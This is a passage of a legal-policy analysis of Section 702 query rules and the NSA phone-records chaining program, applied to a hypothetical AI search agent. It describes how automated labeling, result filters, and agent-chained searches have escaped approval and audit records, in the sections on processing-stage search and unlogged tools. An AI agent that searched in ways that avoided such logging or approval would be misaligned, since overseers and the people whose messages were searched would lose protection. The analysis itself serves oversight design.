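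A government lawyer could still use the court's reasoning to argue that the analyst's question and all twelve searches are one query with one justification, because everything from the terms to the results is a single act. The statute also allows a query to have "one or more terms". But the court linked the steps to stop the government from separating the search from the retrieval, and the chip case has many retrievals. Each new search uses different terms to reach different people's messages. Counting them together would also hide Reyes, because the log would show one query about a foreign company and no US-person term.

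Whether searches 5 and 12 count as queries depends on whether a written description is a "term". Words that a person or program enters to find messages are terms in the ordinary sense, and converting them into an embedding should not change that.

Search 9 is harder to classify because its only input is the embedding of an email. It is not processing, because it retrieves raw messages for a model to use. If an embedding is not a term, the search is not a query either, and only the minimization rules would apply to it. The court's emphasis on the purpose of the rules suggests that it would treat search 9 as a query. Congress could settle the matter by extending the definition of a query to cover any input that software uses to select communications.

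Whether a search counts as a US-person query also depends on the information the agent has about the person. The NSA's minimization procedures presume that somebody known to be in the United States is a US person. When the person's location is unknown, they presume that the person is not, unless there is reason to believe otherwise. If the invoice shows that Reyes works in Texas, the agent should treat her as a US person. If it shows only an email address, the agent could presume she is not one and search for her without triggering the extra protections. Analysts face the same problem, but an agent that moves from address to address in seconds will encounter people of unknown nationality much more often.

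### Moving the search into the processing stage

The court's test is weaker when an agency labels messages before the analyst searches them. Suppose a language model reads every message as it arrives and attaches a label such as "possible export evasion" where it seems to fit. Labeling is processing under the NSA's definition. Months later, the analyst searches for messages with that label. This single query has a good foreign-intelligence reason, and it returns Reyes's emails. Nobody records a US-person query because nobody used her name as a search term.

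The important step came when the model scanned Reyes's mail and flagged it as suspicious, and no rule required a reason for that. The analyst's reason for searching the label may be sound, but it explains only an interest in smuggling in general. An approver who checked that reason would not learn why the model flagged Reyes or how many innocent people's messages carry the same label.

The court would presumably answer that the label has no effect until an analyst queries it. That is true, and it prevents the agency from acting on the label in secret. But the argument was more persuasive for an index, which records that a word appears in a message and leaves the judgment to the person searching. A label of this kind already contains a judgment, and the closer processing comes to analysis, the less an approval at the query stage can control. A court could treat a label that expresses suspicion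 about a person as affirmative use, or require the agency to submit its list of labels for approval.

Similar questions arise when software narrows a query's results. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that the Justice Department eventually concluded that choosing a participant from a menu in an FBI filter tool was a separate query. The FISA court's latest ruling, from March 2026, seems to address the same question. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the judge objected to tools agencies had built to let analysts "process messages". EPIC, a privacy group, has sued ODNI to obtain the ruling.

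## Search tools that ran outside the query rules

The query rules depend heavily on software. At the FBI, the search system requires users to enter a reason and keeps the record that auditors read. If a tool searches without triggering those steps, the user may not realize that any rule applies, and auditors have no record to check.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which approved another year of Section 702 on March 18, 2025, describes three such tools, two at the FBI and one at the NSA. The government redacted their names. Nothing public suggests that any of them used a language model, but a search agent would, like these tools, pick people out of results, mark messages and carry identifiers from one database to another.

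### The FBI's participant filter

The FBI's main system for Section 702 data had an "advanced filter function". A user could choose a case file, or an account or phone number under surveillance, to see its communications. A drop-down menu also listed the "participants", the people in contact with the target, and showed how often each one appeared. The user could then choose a participant to see that person's communications.

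Suppose an FBI agent had a case file on Bellmar Freight, the shipping company in the chip example. If the agent had typed in Dana Reyes's email address, that would have been a US-person query, which requires a written reason and approval within the bureau. The agent could instead have picked her address from the filter's list and seen her messages with Bellmar without giving a reason or getting approval.

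Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division noticed the problem in or around August 2024. The department's Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) explains that these lawyers have no access to the system. They sometimes watch FBI staff use it during office reviews and training sessions, and they have periodically spotted functions that break the rules. An audit of recorded queries could not have found this function, because its searches left no record.

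The division told the court promptly, then took about half a year to decide whether using the filter counted as a query. In February 2025 it reported that filtering did count, because choosing a participant ran a new search of the raw data with that person's account as the term, rather than just sorting earlier results. The FBI switched the filter off on the division's instructions. Later that year it rebuilt the tool to record each use as a query and show the usual prompts, and switched it back on after the division approved the new version.

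Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that it is unknown how long the original filter ran. The government also could not check the past searches. The division told the court it had no historical data on them, though it was still asking the FBI what records might exist.

This leaves the official statistics incomplete. The FBI reported 5,518 US-person queries for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. Each reporting year runs from December to November, so a filter that worked until early 2025 affects both totals. The size of the undercount is hard to estimate. Just Security explains that the FBI's figure now approximates the number of Americans searched for, not the number of searches. The totals therefore omit only Americans whom agents picked from a list and did not also search for in the ordinary way.

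### Whether narrowing results is a new search

Defenders of the filter argue that it only narrowed what a lawful search had already retrieved. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board took roughly this view in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), released on April 2 without a vote by a quorum of the board. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's summary, the menu let agents focus their queries on particular participants, some of whom might be Americans. Officials did not originally consider this a separate query, but the system now records it.

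The National Security Division accepted part of this argument. It told the court that if the first query was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filter's searches would probably have met the standard, because each returned only a portion of the first query's results. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a leading critic of Section 702, similarly told The American Prospect that the information on the listed people "had already been pulled from the bigger pile".

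This argument has some merit. An agent who reads all of Bellmar's messages in order will eventually reach Reyes's without breaking any rule. The filter saves time and spares everyone else who wrote to Bellmar from having their messages read.

But the query standard that the FISA court approved requires a foreign-intelligence purpose, a factual basis and careful tailoring. Narrowing helps only with tailoring. It does not supply the factual basis, because a reason to expect intelligence in Bellmar's mail is not automatically a reason to expect it in Reyes's.

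Under FISA, information about a foreigner can count as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against certain threats, but information about an American must be "necessary to" that ability. The court applies this stricter test to US-person queries, so a search of Bellmar's messages can meet the standard while a smaller search of the same messages, aimed at Reyes, fails it.

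The court considers these rules especially important because a US-person query usually reflects interest in a particular American who could not have been a target, and intrudes on that person's privacy beyond the collection itself. The filter made it easier to single someone out, and its menu also showed who was in touch with the target most often.

The Justice Department's conclusion about the filter weakens the argument that an agent's whole chain of searches is one query. If picking a participant from the results of one search starts a new search, then an agent that goes from Bellmar's mail to Reyes's account has also started a new search.

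The case is harder when the model already has a few hundred retrieved messages and the analyst asks what Reyes wrote. The model can pick out her messages without calling a filter or accessing the database again. A person who skims a printout for her name does much the same thing, and the court's reasoning about retrieval does not obviously apply to either. Goitein wants Congress to cover any search for Americans' information "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved", which would include the model's search and perhaps the person's as well.

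FBI auditors already look at some of this activity. According to the inspector general, when they review a US-person query, they check whether the user then sorted, filtered or searched within the results. But they start from recorded queries, so this check depends on the first search having been recorded.

### Alerts that marked messages

The FBI also ran standing alerts, which automatically marked items containing raw Section 702 information. The FISA court wrote that the alerts potentially involved queries. The concern is understandable because software has to find the items that fit a condition before it can mark them.

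The FBI must generally remove unreviewed raw information within five years after the certification behind it expires. As a side effect, the markings could extend that period, because the FBI's deletion software could treat any marking as a sign that somebody had reviewed the item.

As of September 2024, the government was still investigating one active alert, which marked "empty" items to help staff manage their work. Some of these items were not empty, including emails with no text but with information in their headers, and chats that the system misread after service providers changed their formats. The FBI switched the alert off on October 22, 2024.

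The court had already discussed the alerts in April 2024, so the problem continued for at least six months after that opinion. The 2025 opinion does not give the problem's starting date or identify who first noticed it. The FBI could not determine how much it had kept too long because it could not tell which markings came from alerts. The court thought the intrusion was probably minor, since items marked as empty would contain little data.

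That seems right for this alert, but the episode suggests that a machine's label can have an effect before an analyst queries it. These labels could cause a private message to be kept longer even though no analyst had opened it. If a language model labeled messages "possible export evasion" in a system that worked the same way, the agency might keep Reyes's emails for years longer and be unable to tell afterwards that a machine had made the decision.

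### The NSA's automatic cross-searches

The NSA conducts much of its foreign surveillance under Executive Order 12333, without the FISA court's approval. Analysts choose accounts and phone numbers to monitor under that order. An NSA system then allowed searches of Section 702 data with the same identifiers, and nobody had to confirm that each search met the query standard.

The order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. Its definition includes information about the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of any foreign organization or person. FISA requires a connection to a listed threat, national defense or foreign affairs. An identifier that qualifies under the order might therefore not justify a search of Section 702 data.

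In September 2024 the court called the government's reports on the system insufficient and told it to address whether the NSA could suspend these searches if the investigation was still open at the next report. On October 1 the government replied that it was still studying the definitions and that suspending the automated searches "would significantly degrade" the NSA's ability to produce complete intelligence from intercepted signals.

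In December the government filed a notice that it presented as final. It conceded that the order's definition was broader than FISA's, but argued that executive-branch policies kept the NSA's actual targeting within FISA's definition. It concluded that the difference had produced no improper queries.

The FISA court did not think the government had fully supported this conclusion. It ordered another report by May 1, 2025, on two questions:

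- whether the system could treat an American's identifier as one chosen under the executive order and use it as a search term
- how the executive-branch policies ensured that every search met all three parts of the query standard

The question about Americans' identifiers was serious because the NSA needs a lawyer's approval for US-person queries. The question about the standard exposed a gap in the government's argument, which had covered only whether the searches sought foreign intelligence. A policy on whom the NSA may monitor abroad does not show that a particular search of a different database has a factual basis or is properly tailored.

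The court nevertheless approved the procedures for another year, finding that on balance the agencies were likely to carry them out lawfully. The published parts of its order did not suspend the searches, so the NSA could continue them while their legality was unresolved. The government had been reporting on the matter since before September 2024, but the 2025 opinion does not show when the searches began, who raised the issue or whether anyone could reconstruct the searches. Even a complete list of them would be of limited use if nobody had recorded why each one met the standard.

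An agent with access to several databases would routinely carry names and addresses between them. The court's doubts suggest that permission to use an identifier in one program does not by itself allow an agency to search for it in another.

The court kept a separate requirement about automation at the NSA. The government must promptly report any change to the rule that a human analyst reviews Section 702 information before the agency sends it out. That rule does more to protect the people named in a finished report than the people whose messages a program searched to write it.

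### The ruling of March 2026

The court's next yearly ruling, dated March 17, 2026, reportedly found the filter problem at other agencies too. The government has not published the ruling, so almost everything known about it comes from press reports and, in part, from unclassified talking points that the Trump administration sent to members of Congress before a vote on renewal.

The New York Times obtained those talking points. The American Prospect, relying on the Times, reported that the ruling requires agencies to re-engineer their filter tools to comply with the rules on queries for Americans' information. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also relying on the Times, reported that the FBI, CIA and NSA may not use such filters to examine the communications of specific people in contact with foreigners. Both accounts can be true if the agencies can resume using the filters after fixing them,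 as the FBI did in 2025.

The approval itself is better established. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) cites three unnamed people who confirmed it. Lawmakers and aides have also confirmed it.

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a one-page brief based on reports in the Times and the Washington Post, describes a second FBI filter similar to the one the bureau had shut down. According to the brief, the FBI used this filter "seemingly with DOJ's blessing", and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The center concludes that the published query counts for 2025 are incomplete at all three agencies.

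If the reports are accurate, that conclusion is reasonable, though the size of the error is unknown. It is unclear from the reports how long the newer tools ran, who found them or whether anyone can reconstruct their searches. It is also unclear whether the second FBI filter is the version that the National Security Division approved in 2025. If it is, the court rejected a fix that the Justice Department had accepted. If it is not, the department's review of the first filter did not lead it to treat the second one the same way.

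The administration wrote its talking points to win votes, so they are a biased source, but that bias makes its admission about the filters more believable. The talking points are a poor guide to the court's legal reasoning. The public cannot tell whether the judge counted every narrowing of results as a query, or only the selection of a person from a list, and the difference would matter a great deal for a search agent.

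In April, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that would have required an inspector general's report on the FBI's "advanced filtering tool", with a classified briefing for all senators.

### The missed deadline

The law requires the government to review significant FISA court opinions and make them public, with redactions, within 180 days. The deadline for the March 2026 ruling was September 13. Baratta (2026) reported on September 24, in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, that the director of national intelligence appeared to be withholding the ruling.

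Recent opinions have often come out slowly, as the release dates that ODNI has announced show:

| Opinion | Released | Days after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| April 4, 2024 | November 12, 2024 | 222 |
| September 17, 2024 | May 2, 2025 | 227 |
| March 18, 2025 | September 12, 2025 | 178 |
| March 17, 2026 | Still secret on November 24, 2026 | More than 252 |

Delay alone is therefore weak evidence of concealment. The government may also have reason for caution, because describing how an intelligence tool works could help its targets. But the 2025 opinion described the FBI filter in detail, with only the system's name and a few other facts redacted. When ODNI (2025) released the September 2024 opinion, it said that the court's legal analysis was unclassified and that officials do not redact to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment. The government could presumably handle the 2026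 ruling the same way.

In April 2026, Senator Ron Wyden tried to amend the 45-day extension of Section 702 to require quick release of the ruling, but Senator Tom Cotton objected. Wyden settled for a letter from Cotton and Senator Mark Warner asking for early publication. Demand Progress complained at the time that virtually no members of Congress had access to a ruling that bore on the legislation before them.

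In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche. They accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded, by November 6, an explanation and the names of the officials responsible. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the filters had let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, written justifications or records.

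EPIC had requested the ruling that month under the Freedom of Information Act. It received no response and sued ODNI in federal court in Washington on November 24.

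## Approving a starting number and letting a computer follow the links

An AI agent that moves from one person's messages to the next, as in the chip example, has a precedent in NSA software that followed links between phone numbers from 2006 to 2019. The software ran under the FISA court's orders and started each time from a number that an official or a judge had approved. The government has declassified many of those orders, so the public can compare what the approvals required with what the software did.

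After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush ordered the NSA, without court approval, to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Each record listed the two phone numbers and the time and length of the call, but not its content. By early 2006 the phone companies were uneasy about handing over the records without a court order, so the government asked the FISA court for one under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which covered business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government conceded that a substantial portion of the records had nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all of them were relevant because its method of tracing contacts worked only on a bulk collection. Judge Malcolm Howard agreed on May 24, 2006, in a ten-page order with no opinion explaining why, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the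 Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

Nobody had to give a reason for collecting a particular person's records, so most of the protection had to come from the rules for searching them. Government lawyers called the main rule "the cornerstone minimization procedure".

### Seeds and hops

An analyst could search the records only with an approved phone number or similar identifier, called a seed. Before approving one, an official had to find "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a terrorist organization on the court's list. This standard is lower than probable cause, but it still requires facts. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, it would be enough if one intelligence report showed that a man had emailed a known suspect to help with a plot and another gave a phone number he was believed to use.

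If an American used the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on activity that the First Amendment protects. The NSA could still count attendance at a rally or a place of worship as one reason among several. Approval lasted 180 days for an American's number and a year for any other. A number already under an individual FISA surveillance order needed no separate approval, because a judge had found probable cause about its user. This exemption did not cover numbers that the NSA monitored under Section 702.

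The approver and the number of permitted steps changed over the life of the program:

| Period | Who approved each seed | Maximum hops | Who held the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 to March 2009 | NSA officials | 3 | NSA |
| March to September 2009 | A FISA court judge | 3 | NSA |
| September 2009 to February 2014 | NSA officials | 3 | NSA |
| February 2014 to November 2015 | A FISA court judge | 2 | NSA |
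| November 2015 to 2019 | A FISA court judge | 2 | Phone companies |

Once the NSA had an approved seed, its software built outward from it, a method called contact chaining. The first hop found every number that had been in contact with the seed. The second found every number in contact with those, and the third went one step further. If each number has *c* contacts that have not already appeared in the chain, the number of new phone numbers at hop *h* is

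$$N_h = c^h$$

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated how many numbers a search would reach if each number had 75 contacts. The first hop would reach 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875. An analyst would see the complete calling records of the numbers in the first two hops. The third-hop numbers would appear only as contacts in the second-hop records.

Doubling *c* to 150 multiplies the third hop by eight, to about 3.4 million numbers. Overlap makes real chains smaller than the formula predicts, since a suspect's friends tend to know one another. But a number that thousands of people call, such as a bank's customer service line, would connect strangers and make a chain much larger. NSA technicians could remove such "high volume" numbers.

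The government itself had proposed the three-hop limit. The court had allowed only two hops in an earlier program covering internet records. The government argued that the limit could safely be higher for phones because a phone, unlike an email account sending spam, cannot easily contact huge numbers of people at once. This was a claim about *c*, but the approver of a seed did not have to estimate how large its chain would be.

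The approval therefore covered one number and a rule for expanding from it. Nobody needed a reason to suspect the people at the first, second or third hop.

### The alert list

On January 9, 2009, Justice Department lawyers discussed the alert list at an NSA briefing on the program (Justice Department, 2009). Within a week, the department had notified the court that the list violated the court's orders.

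The NSA had built the list before the court took over the program in 2006. Each day software compared incoming phone records with the numbers on the list, which interested the agency's counterterrorism analysts, and notified the analysts of any match. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), which Judge Reggie Walton issued on March 2, the list contained 17,835 identifiers in mid-January, and only 1,935 of them, about 11 percent, had met the suspicion standard.

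The court had been relying on a very different description from the NSA. In August 2006, the agency reported that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign one met the standard. It said each domestic number was either one the court had approved or one in direct contact with an approved foreign seed. It gave similar descriptions in all its later reports, including one from December 2008. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was true, and none of them corrected it.

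The government gave two explanations, one of them legal. The court's orders restricted access to "archived data", which some NSA staff took to mean records that had already reached certain databases. On that reading, the agency could freely check records as they arrived. Walton wrote that this interpretation "strains credulity", because the NSA decided where and when to store the records and so could have made the rule optional.

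The other explanation was organizational. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court that the people who reviewed the first report had understood its terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. This seems plausible for an arrangement that grew out of an older secret program, but it also means that the judges relied on sworn descriptions from an agency that did not fully know what its software was doing.

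The "archived data" argument resembles the later dispute over whether a computer's work on stored messages counts as processing or as a query. In both cases the agency put an automated step before the point where the rules began to apply. The alert list would probably fail the test the court approved in 2023, because it showed matches to analysts.

The government said in its defense that the alert list flagged matches but did not build chains from unapproved numbers. The NSA reviewed all 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the program since 2006 and found that 31 had started with the alert list. It said none had come from chaining on an unapproved number. Walton still treated the daily comparison itself as the violation, because it searched Americans' records for thousands of numbers that nobody had approved.

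The NSA's own review also found a second automated system that had searched the records with unapproved numbers from May 2006 until February 18, 2009. It told analysts whether a number appeared in the agency's databases and gave some information about the number's calling activity. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts manually searched with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realizing which database they were using. The NSA changed its access software and retrained its staff, but two analysts then used another 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. Walton concluded that the restrictions on the program had "never functioned effectively".

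### Six months of case-by-case approval

Walton thought the program's record was bad enough to question its value as well. Over nearly three years, the government could cite 2,549 phone identifiers passed to the FBI and three new preliminary investigations. He did not find the opening of an investigation very significant in itself. But officials had sworn that the collection was vital to national security, and he let it continue while taking away the NSA's power to approve its own searches.

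From March 2, 2009, the government had to file a motion with the court for each number it wanted to search, giving the facts behind the suspicion. If there was an imminent threat to somebody's life, the NSA could search first but had to tell the court by 5 p.m. the next business day. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009), issued on July 9, kept the same rule. Walton ended the rule in early September, after the NSA finished reviewing its systems and proposed more detailed restrictions.

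During those months, the government reported another violation. The NSA had been putting the results of its chaining searches, including information about Americans, into a database that other intelligence agencies could access. Judicial approval of a seed could not have prevented this, because the approval came before the search and the violation happened afterwards. It could not have caught the alert list either, because the list ran without anyone having to ask permission.

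Walton's order addressed this second weakness by prohibiting all access to the records, with listed exceptions that included case-by-case approval. The NSA had also installed a block in February to keep automated processes out of the records. A judge's review of individual requests works much better under those conditions than it would if software could reach the same data without a request.

### The automated query process of 2012

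On November 8, 2012, the FISA court gave the NSA permission to automate searching again. Software would regularly run searches on every approved seed, out to three hops, and copy the results into a separate database called the "corporate store". Analysts could then search the store instead of the full collection.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2014), dated January 3, set much looser rules for the store. Trained staff could search it for any valid foreign-intelligence purpose, even with numbers that had never met the suspicion standard. They could apply the NSA's full range of analytic methods to the results. The order did not require an auditable record of these searches, although other NSA rules may have.

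The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board estimated that if the NSA used about 300 seeds a year, the store would contain records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. The estimate multiplies the 421,875 numbers in the Board's earlier example by 300. This assumes that no two seeds have contacts in common, so the total is better read as an illustration of scale than as a count.

Approving a seed would then have determined which records entered the store, but not whom analysts looked up in it. An analyst could have searched for somebody three hops from a suspect without suspecting that person. Suspicion about 300 numbers would have opened the records of millions of others to ordinary intelligence searches.

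The system never went into use for analysis. emptywheel's *Omaha! Omaha! The Alert That Won't Alert* (2014), a post on a surveillance law blog, reports that a footnote in the government's February 2014 motion shows the NSA had still not managed to run the process. PCLOB's January 2014 report had described the process as if it were operating. The court then allowed it only for development and testing, and on March 28 dropped the approval, according to emptywheel's *NSA Tried to Roll Out Its Automated Query Program*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse attributes the change to technical problems that kept the NSA from meeting the court's requirements.

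The looser rules still mattered in practice because they also applied to the results of searches that analysts ran by hand. Those results could stay in NSA systems beyond the five-year limit on the original records, and analysts could search them with unapproved terms and combine them with data from other programs.

The 2012 approval did have some useful features. The NSA could not add or change an automated query process without review by its own lawyers, the Justice Department and the court, and it had to report to the court on the process about every thirty days. The software would have checked whether each seed's approval had expired. It would also have been easier to hold to time limits than analysts were. If a number was connected to a terrorist group only for a certain period, the software would have limited first-hop results to that period, whereas analysts searching by hand had to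 filter out the other records themselves.

### Judges return to the seeds

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program. The following January, President Obama announced changes, and on February 5, 2014, the government asked the court to take over approving seeds and reduce the maximum from three hops to two. The court agreed the same day.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Granting the Government's Motion to Amend* (2014) treated the shorter chain as an easy question, because fewer hops would expose fewer Americans' records and a number three hops from a suspect was less likely to have intelligence value.

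The court found its own new role harder to justify. Citing *Johnson v. United States*, it accepted that a neutral judge would reduce the risk of mistaken searches. But under FISA the executive branch generally applies the rules and the court oversees it, and the judges had no obligation to take on the work. The court agreed partly because the executive had asked, and partly because approving a seed resembled its usual job of deciding whether there is probable cause. It was confident it could handle the work as long as the number of seeds stayed close to the existing level. The NSA had used fewer than 300 in 2012. In an emergency, the agency's director could approve a seed and seek the court's permission within seven days.

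The amendment required a judge to approve each starting number but kept the suspicion standard that NSA officials had been applying. The two-hop limit probably protected more people than this change did. If each number had 75 contacts, the limit cut the phone numbers at the end of each chain from 421,875 to 5,625. To achieve a similar reduction at three hops, judges would have had to refuse about 74 of every 75 starting numbers that NSA officials had been approving, and nothing in the court's order suggests that the officials' judgment was that poor. The amendment also did not change the rule about analyzing results, so analysts could still apply the full range of NSA methods to what a chain returned.

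### The USA FREEDOM Act

Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records under FISA with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, which took effect that November. From then on, the phone companies kept the records and the NSA had to request them.

NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016) describes the steps. The FBI applied to the court with a seed, and a judge decided whether the facts met the suspicion standard. The NSA then sent the phone companies the seed and any first-hop numbers it already knew from earlier results or other surveillance. The companies returned matching records. The NSA added newly discovered first-hop numbers to its next request and could repeat the process for as long as the order lasted, up to 180 days at a time, but could not go past the second hop.

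Suppose a judge approves a suspect's Washington number, and the records show a call from it to a number in Maryland. The Maryland number goes into the next request, and the phone company returns that number's records, including a call to a third number. The judge never saw the Maryland number or any reason to be interested in its owner. This is the closest the phone program came to a search agent, because software used a result from one search to write the next request.

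ODNI published the number of orders, targets and records each year in ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities*:

| Year | Orders | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151,230,968 | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | About 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | About 434 million | 39.5 million |

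The number of approvals judges issued fell by about two-thirds between 2016 and 2018, while the number of records collected nearly tripled. The number of approvals was therefore a poor measure of how much data the program collected.

The number of records is not the number of people or calls. The Washington Times (2017) noted that the 2016 total included duplicates, and the NSA counted a record again each time a company sent it. The NSA also counted a person with four approved phone numbers as one target. But emptywheel's *I Con the Record Transparency Bingo (4)* (2017) showed that the figures are hard to explain if each target had 75 contacts, because the 42 suspects and their 3,150 contacts would each have made about 130 calls a day, or 65 if every record had a duplicate.

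A larger chain fits better. If each phone produced 20 records a day, including duplicates, the 2016 total would require about 20,700 phones, or nearly 500 direct contacts per target. This is a rough estimate that a few very busy numbers could change greatly, but it suggests that 75 was too low for the government's actual targets or that the chains included business numbers.

### A wrong link at the first hop

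The program ended after the companies sent records that the law did not allow and the NSA's software requested such records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that, in one set of incidents, the NSA's system automatically requested a second hop based on the wrong piece of data instead of the number that finally received the call. The published report redacts what that data was.

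The statute does not use the word "hop." It lets the government demand a "second set" of records using information identified from the first. The board thought that applying this language to how phone networks route calls raised difficult legal questions. Judges had approved the seeds, but the requests went wrong at a step that involved no judge.

Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the government technology publication FCW that one bad record at the first hop could produce a huge number of bad ones at the second. In the 75-contact example, each wrong first-hop number would bring in up to 75 others. An analyst searching by hand can spread an error in the same way, but has a chance to notice an odd-looking number before using it, whereas the NSA's system sent the next request automatically.

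In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the act because it could not separate out the ones it was entitled to keep. It stopped using the program in early 2019, and Congress let the authority expire in March 2020.

### Fixed links and chosen links

In the phone program, the seed, the hop limit and the stored records together determined the result, because two numbers either had been in contact or had not. A judge who approved a seed did not know whose numbers the search would return, but did approve a definite rule for finding them, and an auditor could later run the same search and check the result. No similar rule constrains a search agent whose language model decides which of 20 messages to follow up, or searches by meaning instead of by contact between people.

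An AI agent might expose far fewer people than the phone program's three-hop chains, because it can follow one promising lead and ignore the rest. The program's software followed every link, including those to people nobody had any reason to look at. However, an agent's choices would be harder to predict or check.

A limit on distance could still apply to the agent's searches for names, numbers and addresses. The operator could count how many steps separate each search term from the analyst's own words and make the agent stop after two. In the chip example, the agent would have stopped after reading the shipping manager's mail, before it searched for the invoice that led to Dana Reyes. The analyst could then have asked for permission to continue, citing the messages found so far.

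## Approving the rules for searches in advance

In the phone program, a judge or an NSA official approved each starting number. Under Section 702's yearly approval, agency staff apply the court's rules to each search themselves, and no judge sees the search terms beforehand. This lets the agencies run thousands of searches a year, but the protection then depends on what the rules require and whether staff follow them.

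### The standard for each query

Four agencies may search raw Section 702 data: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC). With a few exceptions, their queries must be "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court set out the three parts of this standard in its March 2025 opinion:

- *Purpose.* The person running the query must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence.
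- *Factual basis.* That person must have specific facts that make the query reasonably likely to retrieve it.
- *Tailoring.* The query must be reasonably designed to avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily.

The factual basis serves the same purpose as probable cause in a warrant. An FBI agent's mere curiosity about an American's foreign friends is not enough, but finding the American's number in a captured terrorist's phone may be. The tailoring requirement excludes overly broad search terms. A search for "Reyes" alone would return the messages of everyone with that surname, so it would probably fail even if the agent had a good reason to look for Dana Reyes.

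If a term identifies an American, staff must also put the factual basis in writing. Whether somebody else has to approve the search depends on the agency and the person:

| Search | What must happen first |
|---|---|
| CIA or NCTC, for an American | Written statement of facts |
| NSA, for an American, in the content of messages | Written statement of facts and approval by an NSA lawyer |
| FBI, for an American | Written statement of facts and approval by a supervisor or an FBI lawyer |
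| FBI, any batch job (many queries under one justification) | Approval by an FBI lawyer |
| FBI, for a religious organization or leader | Approval by an FBI lawyer |
| FBI, for a politician, a journalist or their organization | Approval by the FBI's deputy director |

FBI staff may search for an American's information without prior approval if the search could help prevent a death or serious injury. The bureau can search data from only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets, because it receives a target's messages only when the target is relevant to one of its full national security investigations.

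The approvers all work for the agency that wants to search. They are more like the officers in *Johnson v. United States* than like a magistrate, although a lawyer who isn't working on the case has less at stake than the agent who is.

### The rulings of 2018 and 2019

The FBI did not always have to write down its reasons for a search. The 2017 reauthorization act required agencies to record US-person search terms. In March 2018, the government sent the FISA court procedures under which the FBI would log all its search terms without marking which ones identified Americans. *Summary* (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019) describes the dispute that followed.

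The government argued that the act did not require a separate record of search terms associated with Americans. It noted that Congress had exempted the FBI from publishing counts of such searches, and warned that staff would lose time finding out whether each person was American, or would stop searching. In October 2018 the court rejected these arguments. It held that a log mixing Americans' terms with everyone else's was not a record of Americans' terms, that the exemption concerned public statistics rather than oversight, and that a practical burden could not override the text of the law.

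The court accepted the FBI's search standard, which at the time also allowed searches for evidence of a crime, but objected to how staff had used it. They had run many unjustified searches for Americans, some of which suggested that staff misunderstood the standard or were indifferent to it, and FBI policy encouraged them to search Section 702 data as routinely and widely as possible. The court held that the procedures violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment.

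The government had offered to have an FBI lawyer approve some batch queries before anyone looked at the results. The court found that staff could still run too many searches without approval. It preferred a proposal from its outside lawyers that FBI staff write down why a search for an American met the standard before reading the contents of any message it returned.

The government appealed. In 2019 the Court of Review upheld the ruling on record-keeping but did not decide whether the law also required written reasons. The FBI still had to change its procedures. No appeals court has said whether the Fourth Amendment requires staff to record a reason for each search.

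The 2018 proposal relied on a pause between running a search and reading the results. People pause there because they see a list of results before opening any. A search agent passes the results straight to a language model, so there is no pause unless somebody builds one into the software.

### Improper searches and the fixes

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that Justice Department lawyers had noticed a marked rise in improper FBI searches from about 2016, before the court's ruling. The lawyers attributed many of these searches to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the standard, and many came from large batch jobs. Between 2019 and 2021, after the ruling, they found tens of thousands more improper searches in batch jobs.

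In May 2023 the government released an April 2022 FISA court opinion, and press accounts based on it reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. One batch search covered over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department concluded that only eight of the search terms were connected closely enough to foreign influence to meet the standard.

Software caused some of the improper searches. FBI staff often search several databases at once, and until 2021 the system included Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so many people searched intercepted messages without meaning to. A person who doesn't know that a search covers foreign intelligence cannot have the purpose the standard requires, even if the court has carefully reviewed the standard's wording.

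The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff trace the changes that followed:

| When | What changed at the FBI |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | A lawyer must approve batch jobs of 100 terms or more |
| Summer 2021 | Users must opt in to search Section 702 data |
| 2021 | Staff must write a reason before reading messages that a search for an American returned |
| 2022 | Searches for politicians, journalists and religious figures need approval |
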